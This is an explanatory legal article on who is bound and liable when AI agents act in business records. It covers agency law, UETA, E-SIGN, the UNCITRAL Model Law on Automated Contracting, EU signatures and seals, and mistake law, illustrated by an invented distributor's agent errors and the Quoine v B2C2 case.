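# Accountability for AI agents' transactions in accounting, payroll and customer communications

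## What agents do in business records, and what accountability means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps and carry them out through other programs, such as a ledger, a payroll system or a mail account. Businesses use agents to post accounting entries, match and pay supplier invoices, prepare payroll and contact customers, often without anyone reviewing each action before it takes effect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes this autonomy in its definition of an agent, which selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Accountability for an agent's actions depends on how the law connects them to a person or company, what the records show about them, and who pays when they are wrong.

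### From a goal to a changed record

An agent starts with a goal in ordinary language, such as clearing the week's supplier invoices. Its model reads the records it needs, picks a first step and sends a request to another program, usually through an application programming interface (API), a standardised way for programs to exchange instructions and data. The request includes a credential, such as a login or a digital key. If the credential has the right permission, the receiving program carries out the request and returns a result, which the model uses to pick the next step. By the end, the agent has created or changed the business's records, such as a ledger entry, an order to the bank, a pay run or a sent message. Some of these are regulated business records, which the law requires the business to make, keep accurate or be able to produce.

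*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, describes an accounts payable agent that reads incoming invoices, extracts the fields, matches them to purchase orders and delivery receipts, proposes the account to charge and drafts messages about discrepancies. Independent matching and tolerance checks release routine items to a payment proposal, and exceptions go to people. Partial deliveries, unit conversions and invoices without a purchase order cause most of the problems. On its earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Intuit, which makes the QuickBooks accounting software, described a payroll agent that collects hours directly from employees, looks for anomalies and texts the customer a draft payroll, which a person then approves.

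Companies automated this kind of work long before they had language models. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private US body, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) contrasts older rule-based bots, which execute predefined tasks, with generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic and "can be confidently wrong". An agent may treat two near-identical invoices differently. Like any automation, it can also repeat one small error across thousands of records. COSO therefore advises companies to treat an output as a claim that needs validation.

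An agent's credentials matter as much as its model. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing, the ledger and the payment system can reduce decades of financial controls to a single identity. Tasks that three or four employees once divided can then run under one login.

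Estimates of how widely businesses use these agents depend on what is counted. In August 2026, Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) reported that over 75 percent of Intuit Enterprise Suite customers used its AI agents every month to keep books current, automate transaction work and close the accounts faster. Two months later, PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reported that 80 percent of finance teams used generative AI for cash flow management, up from 16 percent a year earlier, but only 5 percent used agentic AI for it, compared with 6 percent in 2025. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Intuit is a seller describing customers of one product, and it counts any monthly use of an agent, however closely a person checks the result. The PYMNTS figure covers only cash flow management,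 where most finance departments have so far kept the decisions for themselves.

### A distributor and its agent

Take an invented US distributor with 200 hourly staff. It buys an agent from a software vendor, whose product runs on a model that another company developed. The agent works under the accountant's login. Three things go wrong:

- The agent accepts and books a supplier order at $480,000, where the intended figure was $48,000, and pays it. The difference is $432,000.
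- It drops 1.5 overtime hours a week from each worker's pay for 26 weeks. That makes 39 hours per worker and 7,800 hours across the staff.
- It places 3,000 marketing calls in an AI-generated voice to people who had not consented to them.

The distributor is the *deployer*, the business that uses an AI agent for its own affairs. The *vendor* sold it the agent or the software the agent runs in, and the *developer* trained the underlying model. The accountant is an employee whose credential the agent used and who may not have known about the particular transactions. The counterparties are the supplier, the workers and the people who answered the phone. Regulators are also involved because they enforce the rules on wages, tax, accounting and telemarketing.

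The roles of vendor and customer sometimes overlap. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Intuit had signed a multi-year partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Intuit planned to build its own agents for core work such as accounting, payroll, tax and cash flow, which makes it a vendor. For more specialised needs, its customers and partners could build their own agents on models like Claude. One example was a winery's agent that monitors the weather and adjusts shipping to keep the wine from freezing. A customer that builds its own agent has taken on part of the vendor's job, and anyone settling a dispute about bad design will have to consider that.

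### Four questions

People who ask who is "responsible" for an agent's mistake are usually asking several things at once.

*Whose act was it?* Attribution is the legal step that treats an action by software as the act of a particular person or company. Until then, the $480,000 order is only data in two computer systems.

*Was it permitted?* The answer depends on authority, which is the permission, within limits, to act for another. Permission is rarely spelled out in full. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant who is told at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned price, but the instruction was urgent and left the method open, so the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive courier.

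A business can be bound by a promise it never permitted. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, recounts *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a 1917 case about a record company that sent singers on promotional recitals. The company had allowed its human agent to promise singers payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised ordinary, unconditional fees, and the court held the company to them because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent has permission because of something the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) said or did. In a 2006 case that also involved a human agent, a seller of scrap railcars relied on a buyer's email address at a company's domain, and the buyer's check for $115,757.36 bounced. The court refused to hold the company to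 the deal because an email address alone shows too little about what its holder may sign.

*Liability* is the duty to pay or exposure to a penalty. The party to whom an act is attributed is often liable for it, but not always. A correctly booked invoice is the company's act, but it harms nobody, so there is nothing to compensate or punish. Other parties can also be liable. For example, a vendor may owe money for a badly designed product even though the order was the distributor's act.

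Evidence is a separate problem because the technical record and the legal answer can differ. As Blycha and colleagues point out, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Their paper proposes a registry to fill this gap, which gives them an interest in overstating it, but the distinction holds. A login that can release $480,000 shows what the software was able to do, but is little evidence of what the owner had allowed. The distributor's agent shares a human login, a practice that Uniqus Consultech would prohibit. This makes it harder to prove who did what, since the records may show the accountant's name on the agent's work.

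### Three routes to liability

Breaching a contract or statute has its own legal consequences, and much of the argument over the supplier order will be about contract law. Tort law, which covers civil wrongs even between people who have no contract with each other, provides three more ways to hold someone liable.

Under *strict liability*, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines the rule as requiring only proof that the defendant acted and that the action caused harm a court can redress, by damages or by an order to stop. A standard example is a firm that blasts rock, which must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charges. It is unsettled whether the law should treat deployers of AI agents the same way. Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage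 businesses from using agents at all unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

A *negligence* claim requires the injured person to prove more: that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Most courts also consider the injured person's own fault, and either reduce the damages in proportion or refuse them altogether if that person was more to blame. When an agent makes the error, the argument is about what people did beforehand, such as which permissions the deployer granted, which checks it ran, what the vendor tested and what warnings the vendor gave. The standard of care is also likely to change. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at the firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz caution that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards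 are more settled.

*Vicarious liability* makes one person answer for another's wrong. Its main form is *respondeat superior*, under which, according to Kleinberger (2011), an employer is automatically liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. The employer is liable even after hiring, training and supervising with perfect care, but not if the employee left the scope of the job on what the cases call a "frolic" of his own. The doctrine requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, which makes it hard to apply to software.

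### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" has an older legal meaning. The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes judge-made agency law, and US courts often consult it, though it does not bind them. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which obliges the agent to put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

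Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a governmental entity, or an organisation or other entity with legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that, under comment e to that section, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, compares programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and notes that statutes that use the term "electronic agent" also treat the program as a tool.

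Desai and Riedl add the practical reason that the sanctions agency law uses against human agents do not work on software. A human agent who exceeds his authority may lose pay, become liable on the deal himself or face punitive damages. A program has no money and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit, so any legal pressure has to fall on a person or company that can change how the software works. Companies, being legal persons, can also be agents. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, a vendor of AI screening software, had acted as the agent of the employers who used the software. The claim concerned the vendor, so the court did not have to treat a program as a person.

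Some scholars would go further. Powell points out that comment e describes software "[a]t present", and argues that the drafters had in mind automated programs that follow fixed instructions, whereas newer systems respond to situations nobody anticipated. He would recognise such systems as persons for agency law, either directly or by placing them in control of a limited liability company. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds an apparent consensus against treating AI agents as agents at common law, but cites writers on both sides, including one who thinks the law should treat a principal who uses a computer as he would use a human agent as if he had used a human agent. Gervais and Nay (2026) take a middle position in *The Phantom Agent*. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals through doctrines that courts already apply.

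For most transactions, the tool theory and the middle course both hold the business that deployed the software responsible. They may give different results when the business says it never allowed what the software did. Applying the rules for human agents could bring in the frolic exception. DeMott rejects the comparison with human agents and argues that a malfunctioning program, even one that fails in ways its designer or user did not anticipate, leaves the user in the same position as a malfunctioning fax machine would.

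## How the law ties an electronic agent's act or signature to a person

The US rules on contracts made by software predate AI agents, and their drafters had online shops and linked ordering computers in mind. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to enact, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in July 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

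UETA's drafters wanted to stop courts from rejecting records and signatures merely because they were electronic, and they left matters such as mistake and the terms of a contract to existing law. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court may infer that agreement from the circumstances. It also covers only "transactions", meaning dealings between at least two persons. The official comments, which courts consult but need not follow, extend the Act to internal accounting records that relate to a transaction. The distributor's ledger entry for the supplier order is therefore covered. An entry for wear on the distributor's own trucks probably is not, because it involves nobody else. The Act also excludes the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code on checks and funds transfers, so other rules decide whether the bank could properly pay the $480,000.

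### Why the definition covers AI agents

Section 2 of UETA defines an electronic agent as software, or another automated tool, that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to answer electronic messages, wholly or partly without a person reviewing or acting. The comments give the example of a carmaker whose computer receives stock information within pre-programmed limits and sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and starts the shipment. Both companies have acted through electronic agents. If an employee of the supplier reviews the order first, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the deal still counts as an automated transaction.

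The definition doesn't depend on how the program picks its steps, so it covers an AI agent as well as a reordering script. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes in *From Chatbot to Checkout* that AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases for their users under these provisions. Where a person approves each action, as with Intuit's draft payroll, the approval is a human act, and the law needs no special rule to attribute it to that person.

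The comments are less clear about autonomy. The drafters called an electronic agent a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own". But they also wrote that artificial intelligence might, within the useful life of the Act, produce programs that learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, "with the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically". In that case, they wrote, courts could construe the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

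The drafters did not explain what such an interpretation would change. A court could read the passage as allowing it to keep learning programs within the definition, so that their users stay bound. A business trying to escape a bad contract could instead argue that a program with something like a will of its own is no longer a tool, so the reason for binding its user no longer applies. Proskauer also notes that UETA makes no provision for software whose actions might count as the result of its own intent.

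Keeping unpredictable programs inside the definition of an electronic agent makes more sense than excluding them. The Act's rule that electronic agents can form contracts would not cover an excluded program, which is an odd result under a statute meant to make automated dealings enforceable. Exclusion would also give businesses a reason to prefer unpredictable software, because contracts made by less predictable programs would be easier to disown.

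### Section 9 and "the act of the person"

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". "Person" includes a corporation. The comments add that a person's actions include those of human agents and those of an electronic agent, so that nobody can ascribe a record to the machine itself. They give three examples in which both the record and the signature belong to the person:

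- The person types their name in an emailed purchase order.
- An employee with authority types the person's name in the order.
- The person's computer, programmed to order goods when inventory information falls within particular parameters, issues an order that includes the person's name.

The distributor's order fits this scheme whether the accountant or the agent sent the acceptance. The supplier may be unable to tell which of them did, because the agent worked under the accountant's login, but this hardly matters for attribution to the company. The acceptance is the company's act through an employee if the accountant sent it in the course of her job, and through a tool if the agent sent it. The difference matters inside the company, when somebody asks whether the accountant did anything wrong.

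The third example, however, involves a computer that stays within the parameters its owner set, and the comment does not cover a tool that exceeds them. An AI agent usually has a goal and a set of permissions, and the distributor will argue that nobody gave it parameters that allowed a tenfold error. The supplier can point to the Act's introductory note, where the drafters wrote that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. A court is more likely to attribute the order to the distributor and then consider the wrong figure under the law of mistake.

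Anyone who relies on a record can prove attribution "in any manner". The content of the message, a past course of dealing or the line printed across the top of a fax may be enough. Section 9 of UETA names one kind of proof, the efficacy of a security procedure, which is a method of checking who a message comes from or whether it has changed. It can be as simple as a phone call or a PIN, or as elaborate as public-key cryptography. The drafters expected such procedures to matter most when a business claims that a hacker sent the message. But a security procedure creates no presumption under UETA. A stronger one only carries more weight as evidence, and the business can still answer with evidence of forgery.

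Even when a record is attributed to a person, its effect under section 9(b) depends on the context in which it was created, including any agreement between the parties. A court could hold that the acceptance was the distributor's and still decide, from earlier emails quoting $48,000, that both sides knew the real price.

### Contracts that no individual has read

Under Section 14 of UETA, electronic agents on both sides can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. Although a contract traditionally requires two parties to show agreement, a party can't argue that it never agreed because its staff never saw the terms. An electronic agent can also contract with an individual, for example when the individual does something, such as clicking a button, that he is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the program complete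 the deal. Other law determines the terms of the contract. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the section almost word for word.

Under section 14, two programs "may" form a contract, but a court still has to find an offer and an acceptance in what they exchanged. If the supplier's system sent only a price list and the distributor's agent replied "approved", section 14 does not make the exchange a sale.

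According to the comment to section 14, the missing human intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". In 1999 a company that used an ordering system had usually programmed it or paid someone to program it to the company's specification. But the developer and the vendor programmed the distributor's agent, and the distributor only used it. Proskauer observes that the intentions behind programming and use can now differ, for example if a developer builds a shopping tool to favour a partner's store even where the partner's goods are poor value. The comment does not settle whose intention would count in that case.

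As between buyer and seller, responsibility for the purchase should rest with the user. The introductory note names the user of the machine as the person bound, and a seller cannot see how a developer tuned the buyer's software. Proskauer also doubts that a modest divergence of interests would shift responsibility from the user to the programmer. A serious divergence would strengthen the user's claim against the company that built the tool, but that claim is separate from the dispute over the purchase.

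### "Legally attributable" under federal law

In 2000, Congress passed a parallel statute, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), which covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court may not deny legal effect to a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent took part in forming, creating or delivering it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

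The chapter does not define that phrase, provide a method of proof, or give a way to choose among several companies involved with the software. Section 7001(b) preserves other rules about people's rights and obligations, apart from requirements that a record be written, signed or on paper. A court must therefore find its test of attribution in other law. In a state with UETA, section 9 provides a test, and E-SIGN expressly allows a state's adoption of UETA to replace the federal provisions. But the UETA drafters wrote that section 9 does not alter existing rules of attribution either. The court must ultimately apply ordinary contract and agency law, with the UETA comments on tools as its best guide.

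New York has not adopted UETA, and its own electronic signature statute neither provides for electronic agents nor prohibits them. Proskauer reports that a New York appellate court has treated E-SIGN's rule of equal treatment for electronic contracts as part of state law, and suggests that a court there might apply the federal provision on electronic agents or borrow from UETA. A New York buyer would probably be bound much as a New Jersey buyer would, but would have more room to dispute it.

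The words "solely because" also narrow the federal rule. The rule removes only the objection that a program took part in making the contract. A court may still refuse to enforce the contract on any other ground, including fraud.

### The UN's order of attribution

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepares model statutes for states to adopt, addressed the same problem with AI explicitly in mind. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers "automated systems", including non-deterministic ones, which may produce different outputs from the same input. Like the American drafters, UNCITRAL treats these systems as tools. It did not use the word "autonomous" because it wanted to avoid implying that they have an independent will.

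Between the parties to a contract, Article 7 gives priority to any procedure they have agreed for attributing actions. They might write it into a framework contract or accept it as part of a trading platform's rules. If the distributor and its supplier agree that any order carrying the distributor's digital key is the distributor's order, use of the key is enough to attribute the order to the distributor, whereas under UETA it is only evidence. American companies can get close to the same result by contract.

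If there is no agreed procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide explains that this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may help to identify that person:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who gained benefit or value from the action;
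- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the practices established between the parties.

The guide does not rank these factors, and in the distributor's case they point to different parties. The distributor deployed the agent and stood to receive the goods. The vendor may have had more control over how the agent behaved, since it wrote the standing instructions and could change the model overnight. The accountant supplied only a login. Deployment and benefit probably outweigh the vendor's technical control here, because UNCITRAL drafted the rule for a market in which businesses use systems that others operate and that they can barely control. Under that rule, an agent's acts are not attributed to a company merely because it operates the system for others. The result could differ if a marketplace owner ran its own agent to buy and resell stock, since the owner would then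 be deploying the system and benefiting from it.

The words "for that purpose" leave some room for dispute. A company that uses an agent to match invoices might argue that it never used the agent to place orders, so an order the agent placed without instruction is attributable to someone else or to nobody. The rest of Article 7 makes this argument hard to win. The person need not know about the individual operations that follow from using the system, and under paragraph 3 nobody can deny attribution solely because "the outcome was unexpected". In practice, a business that has given an invoice agent permission to order goods will find it difficult to show that it was not using the agent for that purpose.

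The UN text leaves questions about what a party meant or expected to other law, such as the rules on mistake, and to an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind that would have determined a person's intentions from the system's design and the circumstances in which that person put it into operation, much like the UETA comment on programming and use. It dropped the rule because legal requirements vary too much between countries, and left judges to decide what is relevant. The UN text therefore has no provision on intention, even though it was written for AI. American law has a commentary on intention, but its drafters wrote it for simpler machines.

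Article 7 also separates attribution from liability. Paragraph 4 preserves any rule on the legal consequences of attributing an action to a person. According to the guide, attribution is ordinarily a preliminary step before a court applies liability rules. The Model Law does not affect a user's claim against the company that supplied the system, nor does it displace agency law. An employee or broker who uses an electronic agent for a client may be the "person who uses the system", with the client bound under ordinary agency law.

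A model law has no force until a state enacts it, and no state appears to have enacted this one by the end of 2025. A status table that UNCITRAL (2025) issued in September of that year had no column for it, and the enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) lists for 2025 concern older model laws on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. States may adopt it through a regional text. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says it aims to help member states adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, so the newer law's slow start is not a sign of failure.

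The European Commission has considered integrating the UN Model Law into EU law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported on a discussion paper that the Commission had prepared for a forum on 16 October 2025. The paper's other options included issuing a recommendation and drafting contract terms that businesses could adopt voluntarily. The Commission planned to use an external study, due in 2026, to guide any further initiative. Recommendations and voluntary terms would not bind courts, so under those options each member state's contract law would still determine who is bound.

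### Whose intent stands behind a signature

An electronic signature requires intent, which a mere record does not. UETA defines it as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The federal wording, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section for E-SIGN, is almost identical. With that intent, a typed name, a voice on an answering machine or a click on "I agree" is enough, whatever the technology. The same cryptographic key may produce a signature on one occasion and merely open a system on another, depending on what the person using it meant to do.

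An AI agent is not a person under either statute, so it cannot supply the intent. The accountant is a poor candidate because, although her name may appear under an order, she cannot have meant to sign one she never saw. The remaining candidate is the distributor. A corporation is a person under both statutes, and it can "adopt" a process as well as carry one out. On this view, the distributor formed its intent when it set the agent up to send orders in its name.

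The third example in the comments to section 9 supports that view. When the programmed computer issues a purchase order, both the record and the signature are attributable to the computer's owner, although nobody has considered that particular order. Courts had already faced a similar question with faxes. Some held that a printed letterhead was a signature because the business had adopted it to authenticate its messages, while others found no such intention. Intent can therefore come before the document, but the person relying on the signature has to prove that intent.

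The other side can argue that the statute requires intent to sign "the record", which suggests a particular document. The National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* describes the requirement as a specific intention that the electronic action be a signature. It draws on *Kauders v. Uber* (2021), in which the highest court of Massachusetts observed that clicking a button lacks the "solemnity" of signing a paper document. That case was about people who may not have realised they were agreeing to anything. A business that deliberately automates its purchasing has a weaker complaint. Still, the computer in the UETA example ordered goods within set parameters, so its owner had at least decided what kind of document it would sign.

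General prior authorisation is therefore probably enough for the kinds of document the business set the agent up to sign, but it is doubtful for anything else. Suppose the distributor tells its agent to clear the week's invoices, a supplier's portal will not release an invoice until someone signs a guarantee of another company's debts, and the agent signs. It is hard to identify anyone at the distributor who ever intended to sign a guarantee. A written instruction listing the documents an agent may sign, with maximum amounts, would be good evidence that the business intended to sign those documents and did not intend to sign others.

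Many contracts need no signature, so the only question is whether the agent's act is attributable to the person. But under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a court generally will not enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a writing signed by the party resisting enforcement. This rule does not apply to goods that the buyer has received and accepted, or for which the seller has accepted payment. The distributor's agent paid the $480,000, so if the supplier accepted the money, the distributor probably could not avoid the contract for lack of a signature. The missing signature would matter more if someone had noticed the error before payment.

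Some laws require a particular individual to sign, such as a named officer who must certify a statement. A company can adopt a process as its own signature, but it cannot supply the officer's belief that the statement is true. US rules on drug and medical-device records go further and require each electronic signature to be unique to one individual.

### Signatures and seals in the European Union

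EU law distinguishes between human beings and companies in electronic signing, while American law includes both in the word "person". Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which governs electronic identification and trust services across the EU, only natural persons (human beings) can create electronic signatures. A legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic *seal* instead. A signature is data that someone uses to sign, while a seal is data attached to a document to ensure that it came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

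The Regulation has several grades of electronic signature and seal. The highest grade, "qualified", requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device for creating the signature or seal.

| | US electronic signature | EU qualified signature | EU qualified seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Any person, including a company | A human being | A company or other legal person |
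| Main condition | Intent to sign | Signing data that the signatory can use under their sole control | Sealing data that the company can use under its control |
| Legal effect | Meets a legal requirement for a signature | Equivalent to a handwritten signature | Presumption that the data are intact and their stated origin is correct |

Agents cause problems mainly with the conditions on control. A signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing data under their *sole* control. An accountant who lets an agent trigger her qualified signature whenever it completes a task has given up much of that control, and a court could doubt whether the signature still meets the standard. A company using a seal needs control, but not sole control. It can let software apply the seal, as businesses do when they seal invoices in bulk, without implying that a person read each one.

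A seal therefore suits much of what agents produce, including invoices, account statements, payslips and order confirmations. The recipient mainly wants to know that the document is genuine, and under the presumption the company must show that it isn't. The supplier would have a stronger case that an acceptance came from the distributor if it carried the distributor's qualified seal than if it were an email with the accountant's name at the bottom.

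The seal is less useful to the recipient as evidence of consent, because it carries no presumption that anyone with authority approved the contents. It would be applied as readily to an order for $480,000 as to one for $48,000. The Regulation also leaves national rules on the form of contracts in place. In Germany, for instance, where a statute requires written form and allows an electronic substitute, the civil code requires a qualified signature, so a company seal is not enough. A person has to sign such documents, and the agent can only prepare the draft.

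An American business can approximate an electronic seal by signing in its own name, which UETA allows. The firm's name on a fax may be enough to count as a signature. An agent that signs as "the distributor, by automated system" tells the counterparty more accurately who is signing than one that signs as the accountant, and anyone relying on the signature then has to prove only the company's intent.

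## When the agent does something the business did not expect

The $480,000 order is legally the distributor's act, but the distributor can still try to undo it. Its chances depend mainly on what the supplier knew, or ought to have known, about the error. Neither UETA nor the UN Model Law lets a business withdraw from a contract merely because its own software did something unexpected.

### Errors under section 10 of UETA

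Section 10 of UETA covers a change or error in an electronic record that occurs "in a transmission between parties". The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrated the difference between a change and an error with an order for widgets. If a buyer sends an order for 100 and its computer system turns the figure into 1,000, the record has changed. If the buyer types 1,000 while meaning 100, the buyer has made an error. Section 10 does not cover a wrong figure that an agent posts to the distributor's own ledger and never sends to anyone.

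Paragraph 1 applies when the parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. Suppose the supplier has promised to phone the distributor before filling any order above $100,000. If the supplier ships without phoning, and the call would have exposed the mistake, the distributor may avoid the order (cancel its legal effect), as long as the distributor followed its own part of the procedure. The loss falls on the party that skipped the check because that party could most easily have prevented it.

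This paragraph covers machine errors as well as human ones, so it can protect a business from its own agent's mistakes. But many trading partners have never agreed on such a procedure, and some procedures don't detect the relevant errors. A digital signature that proves nobody altered the message in transit will not reveal that the agent wrote the wrong figure.

Paragraph 2 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who orders 11 lamps from an automated store instead of one. The shopper may avoid the order if the store's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen counts as an opportunity. The shopper must also meet three conditions on learning of the error:

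- promptly tell the store about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the store asks;
- not have used the goods or received any benefit from them.

The last condition can defeat an honest claim, because someone who buys information by mistake benefits just by gaining access to it. The parties cannot exclude paragraph 2 by contract.

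A business that deploys an agent usually can't rely on paragraph 2, because the business is not an individual and the error came from its own software. An employee who mistypes an order on a supplier's automated portal might claim to be the individual in question, but no employee handled the distributor's order. The drafters called an error by the electronic agent itself a "system error" and left it to paragraph 1 or to ordinary mistake law.

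Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read paragraph 2 more generously, as a rule that could let customers reverse purchases their own AI shopping agent got wrong if its provider had not built in a way to correct errors. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. For the distributor, paragraph 2 is more of a risk than a protection, because consumers may be able to cancel orders they placed by mistake if the distributor's agent takes those orders without a confirmation step.

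### Ordinary mistake law

In all other cases, paragraph 3 sends the parties to their contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood apply section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the contract-law counterpart of the Restatement of Agency, to AI agents. Under that section, a party that alone was mistaken may avoid a contract if:

- the mistake concerned a basic assumption on which it made the contract;
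- the mistake materially affected the deal to its disadvantage;
- it did not bear the risk of the mistake;
- the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided or unjust.

Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas. The deployer therefore needs evidence that reached the hotel. Its own logs may prove that the agent made an error, but they are weak evidence of what the hotel knew.

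The Restatement defines a mistake as a belief that does not match the facts, which makes a mistake harder to claim when a business's software made the decision. The distributor has to identify a belief of its own. If its managers believed only that the agent would work properly, a court might call that a bad prediction, which is not a legal mistake. The distributor would have a stronger argument if it showed that someone there believed the goods cost $48,000.

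Everyone who buys an AI agent knows that such systems make errors, but that knowledge alone does not make the distributor bear the risk. The supplier may also argue that it does, because a party bears the risk if it knew that its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. That argument goes too far, since businesses also know that clerks mistype prices, and courts still stop a seller from accepting an offer that it knows to be a mistake.

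### *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered in detail how the law of mistake applies when programs deal with each other. The court had to decide whether to uphold cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98 percent of the orders that kept the market active, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, and bought Ether for them at the best price available.

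That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written software that normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. He had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether in 13 trades for about 3,092 Bitcoin, when they were worth roughly 12 Bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders irreversible.

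Quoine argued that the customers' mistake about the price invalidated the trades. Four of the five judges disagreed. They thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms. The programs on both sides had worked as their programmers designed them to.

The majority added that the defence would fail anyway because B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Its software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop its own responses. The majority held that, for such software, a court should look at what the programmer knew. It should ask whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep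 the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not thought in detail about how a trade at the fallback price might come about.

The relevant period runs from when the program is written to when the contract is made. So a trader who learns of other people's errors and leaves the program running to profit from them cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote it. Quoine also asked the court to consider what the traders would have agreed if they had met on an exchange floor. The majority called this wholly artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results.

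Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen gave an answer the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance objected that the majority required a programmer to foresee errors that had not yet happened, and that it ignored the state of the market at the time of the trade. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have let the court cancel the trades because doing so would not harm B2C2 or any innocent third party.

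The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, but Mance's test would give them almost as much, because it covers only errors that any reasonable trader would recognise at once.

### When a model chose the price

The majority's rule depends on finding a person who decided on the disputed term. Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain why. If an AI agent had set the price, there might be no such person, because the developer would have trained the model without this trade in mind, the vendor would have written general instructions, and the deployer would have supplied a goal.

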